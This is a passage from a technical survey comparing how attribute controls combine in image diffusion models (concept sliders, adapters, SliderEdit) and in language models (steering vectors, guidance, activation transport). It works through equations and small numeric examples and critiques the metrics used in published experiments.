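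The first explanation seems most likely, because Zhu and colleagues describe earlier methods as adjusting one attribute at a time, with a separate pass through the model for each. Stacked adapters don't need separate passes. A simple check would be to load the same two adapters in both orders, with the same strengths, starting step and initial noise.

### Shared weights and attention

Concept Sliders have a separate adapter for each attribute, but *SliderEdit* uses one adapter for every edit. It works with models that edit pictures from written instructions, such as "make her laugh and make her hair curly". To control the laugh alone, the program applies the adapter only to the tokens in "make her laugh". This is called token-level gating:

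output for a token in instruction i = (W + α_i BA) × token

output for any other token = W × token

The adapter learns to suppress an instruction. During training, the adapted model receives two instructions, "make her laugh" and "make her hair curly", with the adapter active on the first. It is trained to match the frozen model's prediction for "make her hair curly" alone. An adapter strength of 1 therefore removes the laugh, 0 leaves it unchanged, and a negative value exaggerates it.

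Gating works only if an instruction's effect depends mainly on its own tokens. *SliderEdit* offers some evidence that it does. When the team replaced one instruction's embeddings with those of blank filler tokens inside the model, that instruction's edit disappeared from the example images.

The quantitative results are less informative. *SliderEdit* uses the average distance between edited and original photographs as a measure of disentanglement. With one, two and three instructions, this distance rose from 0.191 to 0.251 to 0.276 on FLUX.1 Kontext, and from 0.219 to 0.309 to 0.363 on Qwen-Image-Edit. But three successful edits should change a photograph more than one does, so the increase is not evidence of interference.

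*SliderEdit++*, a follow-up (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, October 2026), argues that gating leaves two sources of interference. Every instruction uses the same matrices A and B, so learning to suppress one edit can weaken another. Attention also passes information between tokens, so a change to the "laugh" tokens can affect how the model handles "curly".

The new method penalises overlap between the effects of different sliders. For instructions a and b, the program measures how suppressing each one alone changes the model's prediction. If these changes are δ_a and δ_b, then

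penalty = |δ_a · δ_b| / (‖δ_a‖ × ‖δ_b‖)

This is the absolute value of the cosine between the two changes. It is 0 when they are perpendicular, and would be 0.6 for the age and smile directions in the earlier example. The penalty depends only on what each slider does alone, so it does not directly limit what happens when both are active. Two sliders can have perpendicular effects and still fail when combined, as in the earlier example of a face with one blue eye and one brown eye.

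Another penalty limits the adapter's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix αBA can lengthen an input. If the norm is 0.5, the adapter's contribution to a layer's output is at most half as long as the input. *SliderEdit++* uses this penalty to make sliders smoother, because long training can make an adapter behave almost like an on-off switch. The penalty might also reduce interference, because smaller weight changes interact less.

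Two further penalties encourage intermediate strengths to produce intermediate results. One applies to the model's prediction and the other to image features from a vision network. They make each slider's effect change more evenly with its strength, but sliders can still interact. For example, α₁ + α₂ + α₁α₂ changes at a constant rate when either strength varies alone, but the α₁α₂ term makes that rate depend on the other strength.

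### What the SliderEdit++ comparison measures

*SliderEdit++* also introduces SlideBench, a benchmark with 285 edits of 57 kinds. To measure disentanglement between sliders, the program moves one slider, holds the others fixed and scores how well each image matches a caption for an attribute that should stay the same. The result is the average distance of these scores from their mean:

D = (1/A) × Σ |s_a − mean(s)|

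Here A is the number of images and s_a is the score of image a. If the smile scores are 0.30, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.30 as the age slider moves, their mean is 0.30 and D is 0.01. A lower D is better, although a slider that does nothing would also score well.

The other sliders can be fixed at several settings, so these scores could reveal interference. For example, if the age slider disturbed the smile only when a third slider was high, D would be larger at that setting. But SlideBench averages D over all settings and pairs of sliders, which hides such differences.

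In the multi-slider test, the overall score rose from 0.710 for SliderEdit to 0.881 for SliderEdit++, but this score appears to leave out disentanglement. For single sliders, it averages two measures: whether the edit gets stronger as the slider moves, and whether it does so evenly. The multi-slider results fit the same formula, since SliderEdit++ scored about 0.79 on the first measure and 0.98 on the second, which average to about 0.88. The higher score therefore shows that the sliders work more smoothly, but it doesn't show that they interfere less.

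*SliderEdit++* reports consistent improvements across its metrics, including separate disentanglement scores from CLIP, SigLIP and BLIP, three networks that compare images with text. It also states that these networks often miss small changes and that the scores are not a fully reliable measure of disentanglement.

No published comparison isolates the effect of the cosine penalty. The ablation tests only the three smoothness penalties, with one slider at a time. The overall score was 0.721 without them, between 0.769 and 0.785 with just one of them, and 0.812 with all three. Better disentanglement in the multi-slider test could therefore come from the cosine penalty, the smoothness penalties or both.

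The base model also matters. Retraining the original SliderEdit on the newer model used by SliderEdit++, without any new penalty, raised its single-slider score from 0.651 to 0.721, which is about 44% of the total single-slider improvement. If the multi-slider baseline used the older model, that would explain some of its disadvantage too.

### Mixed attributes in text embeddings

Attributes may also become mixed in the prompt embedding, before the image model starts work. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models*, try to separate them there with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites each embedding as a set of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from them. Ideally, each attribute depends on only a few features, which a user can adjust to control it.

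The autoencoder learns without attribute labels. For SDXL, Ye and colleagues trained it on embeddings from late layers of both text encoders, using prompts that covered 52 attributes and described many people. Varying the people should help the autoencoder separate attributes from identity.

Sparsity does not guarantee that each feature represents a single attribute. If "elderly" and "grey hair" nearly always appeared together in the prompts, the autoencoder could use fewer features by representing both with one. Even separate features can interact inside the image model, so sparse text features address only one possible source of interference. Testing their effect would require comparing sparse and ordinary directions on the same image model at matched strengths.

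### Training images that look too similar

One concept can also suppress another because its training images are too uniform. In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) give the example of the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", which reliably produces the castle but rarely the coaster. Photographs of the castle look much alike, while coasters come in many shapes, colours and materials. Jeong and Lee suggest that the model learns a rigid picture of the castle that makes it hard to include anything else.

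They tested this by varying the training images. For each of three landmarks, they built five sets of 120 photographs, ranging from a set of very similar photographs to a more varied one. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 to associate each set with a made-up name, such as "sks castle". They combined the new concept with other objects in 100 prompts, half of which reversed the order of the two concepts, and generated ten images for each prompt.

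A vision-language model answered five yes-or-no questions about whether each concept was present. If C₁ is the number of positive answers for the new concept and C₂ the number for its partner, then

dominance score = 100 × C₁ × (5 − C₂) / 25

An image with five positive answers for the castle and one for a fountain would score 80, and an image with five for each would score 0.

Dominance generally increased as the training images became more uniform. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of landmark and model. On one model, the mountain's score was about 30 points higher with the most uniform set than with the most varied set, while on the other it was 7 points higher. Further tests with the Minions and Van Gogh's style showed the same pattern.

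Every set for the castle used the word "castle", so the word could not explain these differences. The experiment is strong evidence that uniform training images can cause dominance, although the size of the effect depends on the model.

Jeong and Lee also found that, in 300 prompts they had selected for strong dominance, attention to the suppressed concept often faded within the first few denoising steps. Strengthening attention to this concept and weakening attention to the dominant one lowered the average dominance score by only 7%, from 80.1 to 74.8. Attention therefore seems to contribute to dominance, but either it is not the main cause or this adjustment was too small to correct it.

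These experiments concern concepts named in a prompt, so they apply most directly to adapters that add a subject. Such adapters often learn from a few photographs of one person or object, which may be one reason they combine poorly. A slider trained on opposing prompts does not learn from photographs in the same way. Sliders trained on image pairs might be more vulnerable if all the pairs show similar faces, but the study did not test this.

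### How strong the evidence is for each cause

Correlated training data is the best-supported cause of interference between sliders. CompSlider reduced entanglement by adding random combinations of attributes, and Gandikota and colleagues' preservation prompts had a similar effect by comparing old and young people of the same gender and race. The two methods are otherwise very different, so another feature of the training is less likely to explain both results. *Measured Sliders* also reduced side effects by penalising changes in other attributes, but that method would work whether the changes came from the data or the model's structure.

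Shared adapter weights cannot fully explain interference, because Concept Sliders use separate adapters and still showed substantial entanglement in Zhu and colleagues' test. Sharing could still make interference worse. A direct test would compare one shared adapter with several separate ones, trained on the same edits and base model and with the same total number of weights.

Attention probably matters most when concepts compete for space in the image, as the paired subjects did in Meral and colleagues' tests. Separating attention would be harder for attributes that share a region, such as age and smile, and might also prevent desirable interactions between them.

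Most of this evidence concerns entanglement. Jeong and Lee do measure one concept suppressing another, but Zhu and colleagues measure only the effects of moving one slider and show simultaneous edits only in example images. Breaking correlations in the data might make each slider change fewer unrelated attributes without removing the interactions that appear when many sliders are active.

### The cost of training sliders together

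CompSlider controls only the 16 attributes chosen before training. To add a seventeenth, a developer would need a classifier for it and would have to retrain the network. The original training used about 3 million images and took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, or 128 processor-hours. Chiu and colleagues measured 54 minutes of training for one Concept Slider, so 16 separate sliders would take about 14 hours, although the hardware may have differed. Separate sliders also let a user add a new attribute without changing the old ones.

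Random combinations cover small groups of attributes much better than large ones. With five settings for each of 16 sliders, there are 3,000 possible pairs of settings for two different sliders, but about 153 billion combinations of all 16. CompSlider's training processed about 41 million examples. If each included one random combination, training would have covered every pair of settings many times but less than 0.03% of the full combinations. The network's performance with many sliders active therefore depends on how well it generalises from the combinations in its training data.

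Some random combinations are also contradictory. Five of the sliders control hair colour, so a random set may combine strongly blond hair with strongly black hair. To exclude such combinations, someone would have to decide which correlations are accidents of the data and which follow from what the attributes mean.

SliderEdit can control new instructions without retraining, rather than only a fixed list, if the base model can already carry them out. Its adapter learns to suppress whichever instruction the user selects. This flexibility comes from using the same weights for every edit, which *SliderEdit++* identifies as a source of interference.

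## How image directions correspond to language-model steering vectors

Adding steering vectors to a language model's internal activations as it writes can give its reply several attributes at once, such as formality and cheerfulness. Some image methods work almost the same way. Others act on the image model's output, so their closest counterparts are text methods that combine probabilities.

### How a steering vector is made

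A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It represents each token of the text so far as a list of numbers, and each of its layers adds something to that list, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the final list, λ, with a stored vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary:

P(y | text so far) ∝ exp(λ · γ(y))

A program picks the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

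To build a steering vector, researchers collect some text that shows the desired behaviour and some that does not. They record the activations h at one layer and subtract the averages:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) made a steering vector v for each of 12 concepts, including joy and evil, from 500 responses that showed the concept and 500 that did not. During generation, they replaced the model's hidden activation h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength.

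*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the main steering-vector methods. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token the model generates. Inference-Time Intervention shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens.

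*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) cites a precedent for the technique in image research, where earlier work shifted a model's activations in a direction corresponding to smiles. Subtracting the averages isolates a concept by contrast, as the opposing prompts of a concept slider do, and both methods can also pick up unrelated differences between the two sides. For example, if the formal examples happen to be longer than the others, the "formal" vector will probably make replies longer.

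### Adding log probabilities

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted image guidance to text:

guided log P = log P(no prompt) + s × [log P(prompt) − log P(no prompt)]

Image guidance has the same form as language-model guidance but combines noise predictions, which are proportional to gradients of log probabilities. Language models need no special training for guidance, because they can already continue text without its prompt. With the guidance strength s at 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

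Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, generalised this to any number of prompts or models, each with its own distribution Q_i and weight λ_i:

log P = (Σ λ_i log Q_i) / (Σ λ_i) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Weighting the prompted model by s and the unprompted one by 1 − s produces the guidance formula. If all the weights are positive, the result is an average, so raising one attribute's weight dilutes the others.

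One experiment tested two formulas, each combining several attributes such as happy, simple and sporty, on 1,000 writing tasks. Each attribute strengthened smoothly as its weight increased and the other weights stayed fixed. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, never exceeded 6.2, compared with a maximum of 4.8 for models prompted with one attribute. The main plots show each attribute only against its own weight, so they do not show whether the other attributes weakened.

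Dekoninck and colleagues also used something like semantic guidance's masks. Subtracting a "toxic" model from an ordinary one changes the probability of every token, but their "union" operator can limit the change to tokens that are more probable under the toxic model than under the ordinary one. On Pythia-12B, plain subtraction lowered a toxicity score from 0.264 to 0.183 but raised perplexity from 22.9 to 32.4. The restricted version lowered toxicity to 0.170 and left perplexity at 22.9.

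### Two attributes and three words

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The weather is" and has only three possible next words. The table shows their probabilities with no attribute, with a "formal" prompt and with a "cheerful" prompt. For each prompt, dividing a word's probability by its original probability gives a ratio. Combining the attributes means multiplying the word's original probability by both ratios. For "splendid", that gives 0.10 × (0.30 / 0.10) × (0.20 / 0.10) = 0.60. Dividing the three products by their total, 1.235, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

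| Next word | No attribute | Formal | Cheerful | Product | Both attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.560 | 0.45 |
| splendid | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.49 |
| rotten | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.06 |

The formal prompt multiplies the odds of "splendid" against "nice" by 3.75 whether or not the cheerful prompt is active, so the attributes do not interfere in terms of odds. However, the probability of "rotten" falls by 0.10 with the formal prompt, by 0.30 with the cheerful prompt, and by only 0.34 with both. An experiment that counts how often an attribute appears could therefore find that the effects don't add, even though the log probabilities add exactly.

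This exactness applies to one token at a time. Suppose two prompts both make "A" and "B" equally likely as the first token. After "A", both give "x" a probability of 1. After "B", one gives "x" a probability of 0.9 and "y" 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. Multiplying the probabilities of whole texts would make only 15% of texts start with "B", because the prompts make different tokens likely after it. Combining the prompts token by token makes half of the texts start with "B". Adding scores during denoising causes a similar problem.

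### Adding vectors inside the network

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in a simplified model with no layers between the steered activations and the output, adding αv multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM) before renormalising. M is the token's average log probability in examples with the behaviour minus its average in examples without it. Adding a second vector would multiply the probability by a second factor, as in the three-word example. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also derives a shift in log odds proportional to steering strength, assuming that concepts are linear and nearly orthogonal.

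In a real language model, the combined effect may not equal this product, because the model's layers are nonlinear. For example, suppose a unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, and its output is added to the log odds of "splendid". Its input starts at −1, and the formal and cheerful vectors each add 0.8. Either vector alone leaves the input negative, so the unit still outputs zero. Together they raise the input to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

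Normalisation can have the opposite effect, because language models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. Suppose the activations are (3, 0, 0) and a vector for formality adds (0, 4, 0). Rescaling the result to length 1 leaves a formality component of 0.80. If a vector for cheerfulness also adds (0, 0, 4), the formality component falls to 0.62, even though the two vectors are at right angles. The component for the original content also falls, from 0.60 to 0.47. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a strong enough vector makes the output independent of the prompt.

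### Matching the methods

| Image method | Closest text method | What the user adds |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance, Composable Diffusion | Text guidance, language model arithmetic | Log probabilities or their gradients |
| Stacked concept sliders | Stacked low-rank adapters | Changes to the weights |
| Edits to text embeddings or activations | Steering vectors | Vectors inside the network |

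The formula for stacking low-rank adapters is the same in both settings, and so is the way adapters in different layers interact.

*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś et al., 2026) describes image methods that edit activations, text embeddings or low-rank weights (adapters) as all adding a fixed vector, which is accurate for the first two but only loosely true of adapters. An adapter changes a layer's output by αBAx, which depends on the input x, while a steering vector adds the same αv to every input. An adapter-based slider can therefore affect a face and a wall differently at the layer it edits, while a steering vector's effects can differ only through later layers.

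*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence for the match between activation edits and steering vectors. Its method rescales and shifts each activation so that its distribution resembles the one that occurs with the desired attribute. On text, the method reduced toxicity and increased truthfulness. On Stable Diffusion XL, it raised the share of images in a requested style from about 12% to 95%, while keeping about 80% of the similarity to the original prompt.

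They also adapted Inference-Time Intervention to images by applying the same vector at every image position. It could control style, but the best strength ranged from 1 for style on the image model FLUX to 8 for reducing toxicity on the language model Gemma2-2B. A strength that works in one setting therefore won't reliably work in another. These experiments controlled one attribute at a time, so they show that the method transfers to images but not how vectors combine.

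Entanglement also appears in both image and language models. When *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) applied Contrastive Activation Addition to an image model, the steering vector affected images unrelated to the target concept as much as related ones.

A single direction may also be too simple to represent an attribute. Butt and colleagues prompted FLUX for five stages of an attribute, such as hair from straight to coily, and found that the activations for the middle stages did not lie on the straight line between the first and last. Moving along that line tended to leave the image unchanged and then switch it abruptly. Following a fitted curve improved FID from 47.9 to 28.6. They cite a similar result for language models, which represent the days of the week in a circle. On a curve, the right direction depends on the current position, so applying one vector could move the activations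 to a point where another vector is no longer correct.

### From concept algebra to the causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) developed a theory of concepts in text that drew on concept algebra, which Veitch also worked on. The hypothesis is that a model represents high-level concepts as directions.

Their definition starts with pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". A concept has a word direction if the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point the same way. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Sex and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable.

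This condition is easier to meet than the one for images. Wang and colleagues used species and sex as an example of concepts that can't be separated in images, but the two should be separable in text because the words "man", "woman", "buck" and "doe" all exist. However, the text theory also assumes that the step from "buck" to "doe" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

Park and colleagues define a concept's steering direction as one that changes the concept without affecting any causally separable concept. They prove that it must be perpendicular to the word directions of those other concepts. Adding c times the steering direction u to λ changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by

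c × u · [γ(queen) − γ(king)]

If u is the steering direction for sex, the change is positive. The log odds of "roi" against "king" stay the same because u is perpendicular to the language direction. The proof covers one vector, but the same algebra applies to a sum of vectors, so each vector would change only its own concept, provided the concepts are separable.

To find these steering directions, Park and colleagues needed a suitable way to measure angles. Ordinary angles between word vectors are arbitrary, because a model could stretch all its word vectors and compensate in λ without changing any probability. They therefore define a causal inner product as one that makes the word directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Their version is

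⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Multiplying a concept's word direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives its steering direction.

A small example shows how this differs from adding the word directions. Suppose the word direction for sex is (1, 0) and the one for language is (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees apart. An inner product that makes them orthogonal gives steering directions of (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Each changes its own concept by 1 without changing the other. Adding ten times each direction gives (10, 5), which matches the result of solving for both targets at once in the earlier example with age and smile.

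The formula assumes that a causal inner product exists, that there are enough separable concepts to span the space, and that the values of separable concepts are unrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Even under these assumptions, many inner products are possible, and Park and colleagues chose a simple one without a principle for preferring it to the others.

Tests of the theory on LLaMA-2 covered 27 concepts. Word pairs shared a common direction for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, and most concepts were nearly orthogonal to one another. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not, so it is weak evidence for the theory. The steering tests are more convincing. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most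 likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. Across several contexts, the same vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" relative to "king".

The theory covers only the last step, from λ to the next token. Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers, where most steering vectors act, to future work. The theorem behind concept algebra also concerns only a diffusion model's output, the score, and Wang and colleagues warn that some of their results may not hold for other representations. For both kinds of model, the theory therefore supports combining outputs better than it supports adding vectors in the middle of a network.

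### Finished words and unfinished images

A diffusion model revises the whole image at every step, so later steps can repair an early flaw or make it worse. A language model normally cannot revise a token after writing it, and every later token depends on that token. If a stack of steering vectors had an independent 1% chance of causing a serious error at each token, about 95% of 300-token replies would contain at least one error. This contrast does not apply to language models that generate text by repeated denoising. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies steering vectors throughout that process.

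Images can also show some attributes in separate places, such as a hat and a beard, while in text, formality and cheerfulness often have to share the same words. Text can spread other attributes across sentences, with a joke in one and a warning in the next, but a vector added at every token doesn't control which sentence gets which attribute. For image models, *SHIFT* (2026) varies the steering according to its relevance to each part of the prompt, with the aim of controlling several concepts independently.

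Starting a slider late is most like steering a language model from partway through its reply, which leaves the earlier words unchanged. In an example from *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), adding an "arbiter" vector in the fourth paragraph of a model's reasoning made it commit to a solution and stop. Late steering can change the content and length of the rest of the text, whereas a late slider mostly adjusts a picture whose layout is already settled.

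### How damage shows

Too much steering can distort or blur an image, which viewers will often notice at once. It can also cause obvious failures in text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that strong steering vectors sometimes made punctuation the most likely next token, which led to degenerate output.

They also prove that, in their simplified model, any steering that changes the probabilities makes predictions worse on average. For small strengths, the loss is half the variance of αM across possible next tokens, averaged over contexts, so doubling the strength quadruples it. Applying the same derivation to two vectors gives

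loss ≈ ½ × average variance of (α₁M₁ + α₂M₂)

If two steering vectors promote unrelated tokens, their combined loss is the sum of their individual losses. If the vectors are identical and equally strong, the combined loss is four times that of one vector alone. Overlap therefore increases the loss, as it does for image directions.

Text can also read well but be wrong. When Sanchez and colleagues used strong guidance on arithmetic problems, most responses still ended in a properly formatted answer, but fewer answers were correct. Rodríguez and colleagues' method cut Gemma2-2B's share of toxic replies from 4.2% to 0.6%, but the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3%. A reader judging only the replies' style would probably miss a drop of that size.

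## What experiments with several steering vectors show in language models

Researchers have combined far fewer steering vectors in language models than sliders in image models. The experiments below add two to five vectors at a time. They use models with public weights because adding a vector requires access to a model's activations. They cannot show what fifty vectors would do, but they can test whether several lessons from image models also apply to language models.

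### Early attempts in 2024

One of the first tests came from van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They made vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: short-sighted choices (myopia), wealth seeking, sycophancy, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They counted how often the model's answers to multiple-choice questions matched each behaviour.

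Merging the five vectors into one mostly failed. The team tried sums and averages, with and without tuned weights, but only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Opposition to immigration tended to move the wrong way. With some merged vectors, the model gave the same answer to nearly every question. Some merged vectors may have been too weak and others too strong, because averaging five vectors applies each at a fifth of its strength, while summing them makes a much larger total change.

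Adding each vector at its own layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth seeking shifted about as much as they had when steered alone, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration shifted by smaller and less predictable amounts. Sycophancy did not shift, but its vector had not worked alone either, so this was not a sign of interference. Each answer was a single token, so the experiment did not test whether longer replies would stay coherent.

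Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, studied longer replies from Mistral 7B. They combined a language, such as Italian, with either informality or unsafe content. The best constant strength was 1 for language and informality but 1.5 for unsafe content, so they proposed setting each strength afresh at every token. For each property, the program computes the next-token probabilities without steering (p) and with that property's vector at strength 2 (q). It keeps only the likeliest tokens and sets

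strength = min(KL(p ‖ q), 2)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the only candidates are an English word and an Italian one. At the start of a reply, the unsteered model might give the English word 90% and the steered model give it 10%, which sets the strength at about 1.76. Once the reply is in Italian, the unsteered model might already give the Italian word 90% and the steered model 95%. The strength then falls to about 0.02.

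With two properties active, this method usually gave the best balance between steering and fluency, although simpler schedules also worked well. It tests each property separately against the unsteered model, so it does not measure how the vectors interact at the current token. With n properties, it would need n + 2 predictions per token, as many as semantic guidance needs per denoising step.

### From one vector to four

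*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) provides the clearest test of what happens as the number of steering vectors grows. The researchers made vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions and rhyme, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the requested trait and for coherence. The researchers tuned each vector's layer and strength to express its trait as strongly as possible while keeping average coherence at 75 or above.

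They then combined vectors in four ways. One adds each vector at its own layer and tuned strength. The orthogonalised version first removes the part of the second vector that lies along the first vector. The tuned mean averages the two vectors at their tuned strengths. The unit-length mean rescales every vector to length 1, averages them and multiplies the result by one shared strength. The table gives the results for pairs.

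| Method | Qwen: trait | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Unit-length mean, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Unit-length mean, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Used alone, the same vectors scored about 76 for their traits on Qwen and 72 on Llama, so every method lost at least 15 points when it added a second trait. Each vector was tuned to stay coherent by itself, but using two at those strengths lowered average coherence scores to 40.5 and 47.7. Combining image sliders could likewise make images less coherent, even if each slider works well alone.

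Subbiah and colleagues then combined up to four vectors while the models wrote emails and summaries. As the number of vectors grew, trait scores fell with every method, and with four traits most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2. Coherence also fell, except with the unit-length means, where it rose.

Dilution probably explains that exception. The team set the shared strength at about twice the average length of the original vectors, so averaging two vectors applies each at about its normal length, while averaging four applies each at only about half. That is weaker than nearly all of the tuned strengths, since the search for them started from whole multiples between 1 and 5. The Composite method for image adapters has the same problem. In both cases, a stack can look undamaged because each part is applied too weakly to have much effect.

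### Larger models and three attributes

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, report more success. They steered four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, with vectors for three attributes: a language other than English (one of nine), conciseness, and a weaker tendency to refuse requests. They applied the language vector at an early layer and the other two at a middle layer.

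Their score is the harmonic mean of the attributes' success rates and a rating of whether the reply is relevant and coherent. A single low value reduces a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54.

Combining the language and refusal vectors worked well and outperformed prompting on all four models. Combining language with conciseness did worse than prompting on average, and the results varied more across languages. Using all three vectors outperformed prompting on every model, but with even more variation. Prompting was a weak baseline in that test because the models often refused the prompts. The result therefore shows that three vectors can work together, but it doesn't rule out interference between them.

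### One method for text and images

The most direct comparison between the two kinds of model comes from activation transport, the method that Rodríguez and colleagues applied to both. It rescales and shifts each activation a:

T(a) = ωa + β

The program fits ω and β to examples with and without the desired attribute. A strength between 0 and 1 mixes the original value with the transformed one.

The 2024 experiments used single concepts. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested pairs in text with a successor method, LinEAS, in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*. They trained a separate set of maps for each of five concepts: day, night, elephant, football and fishing. They then applied two sets, one after the other, while Gemma2-2B continued "Once upon a time", and used another language model to identify which concepts appeared. The last column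 gives the single-concept rate multiplied by itself, which is roughly how often both concepts would appear if they did not affect each other.

| Method | Concept used alone | A given concept, in a pair | Both concepts | Both, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation transport | 82% | 17% | 1.3% | 67% |
| LinEAS, without sparsity | 73% | about 52% | 16% | 53% |
| Prompt naming both concepts | – | 39% | 17% | – |

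Both methods fell far short of the expected rate. Activation transport was the better method for one concept but almost useless for two. Even prompting succeeded only 17% of the time, so the small model had difficulty with this task even without steering. The choice of concepts explains little of the shortfall. Day and night are hard to fit into one sentence, but they are only one of the ten pairs.

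Successive maps can overwrite each other. Suppose one map is 0.5a + 4, the other is 0.5a − 2, and the activation starts at 2. Alone, the maps give 5 and −1. Applying the first and then the second gives 0.5, while the opposite order gives 3.5. Each result is closer to the target of the map applied last, as with the replacements in concept algebra.

LinEAS maps have the same form, so overwriting alone cannot explain why they combine better. Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Activation transport fits each layer's map separately, from the first layer to the last. Adding a second concept then changes the activations that reach every later layer, so they no longer resemble those used for fitting. LinEAS trains the maps for all layers together to minimise the total mismatch between the steered activations and the desired ones. The team expected this to disturb the model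 less.

The main comparison does not measure text quality for the pairs. In images, the LinEAS tests again used one style at a time, so they don't measure how well styles stack, although raters preferred its pictures in 63% of choices among three methods. Neither activation transport nor LinEAS has therefore been tested on the same combinations in both text and images.

### Angles that predict failure

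The theory for images gives reason to expect problems when two directions overlap. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea in language models. It studied natural composition, in which a model has to combine two concepts from its input, and used no steering vectors.

One task used questions with two steps, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The model first has to identify George Orwell and then recall a date. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model could answer both parts separately. They recorded its activations on the two simpler questions and subtracted the average for similar prompts, since otherwise the type of prompt would dominate the angles. For two representations a and b, their interference score is

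score = |cos(a, b)| / 2

A cosine of 0.6, for example, gives a score of 0.3. The program never runs the combined question to make its prediction.

On Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell steadily as the score rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions. Grouping averages out much of the variation, so the score predicts accuracy on a single question less well than this correlation suggests. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similar patterns. In a second task, the angle between the vectors for a fact and a language helped to predict whether the model could recall that fact in that language. This did not hold for Chinese on Qwen, perhaps because Qwen learned many facts directly in Chinese and did not need to combine the two vectors.

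These results support a link between overlap and failure but do not establish that overlap causes failure. Rare facts, for example, might have both poorly separated representations and lower accuracy. A steering vector may also change activations in ways that ordinary input never does.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give a further reason not to rely on angles alone. They studied the features in sparse autoencoders and defined the interference between two of them as

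interference = overlap × how often both are active × their typical joint size

Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.5 but are active together in only 1% of cases, while two others have a cosine of 0.1 and are active together in 50%. If the joint size is 4 in both cases, the interference is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.20 for the second, which is ten times as much despite the smaller cosine.

Adding two steering vectors at every token keeps both active, so any overlap between them always has an effect. Each vector can also overlap with features of the text, which vary by prompt. A "formal" vector might disturb a legal letter but not a recipe, even though its angle to every other vector is the same in both.

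### Calibrating strengths to measured effects

Equal coefficients gave image sliders very unequal effects, and the same is true of steering vectors in language models. Kang and colleagues rescaled all their vectors to length 1, yet the strengths they selected ran from 4 to 8 on the Llama models and from 40 to 80 on the Qwen models. A strength copied from one family to the other could be wrong by a factor of ten.

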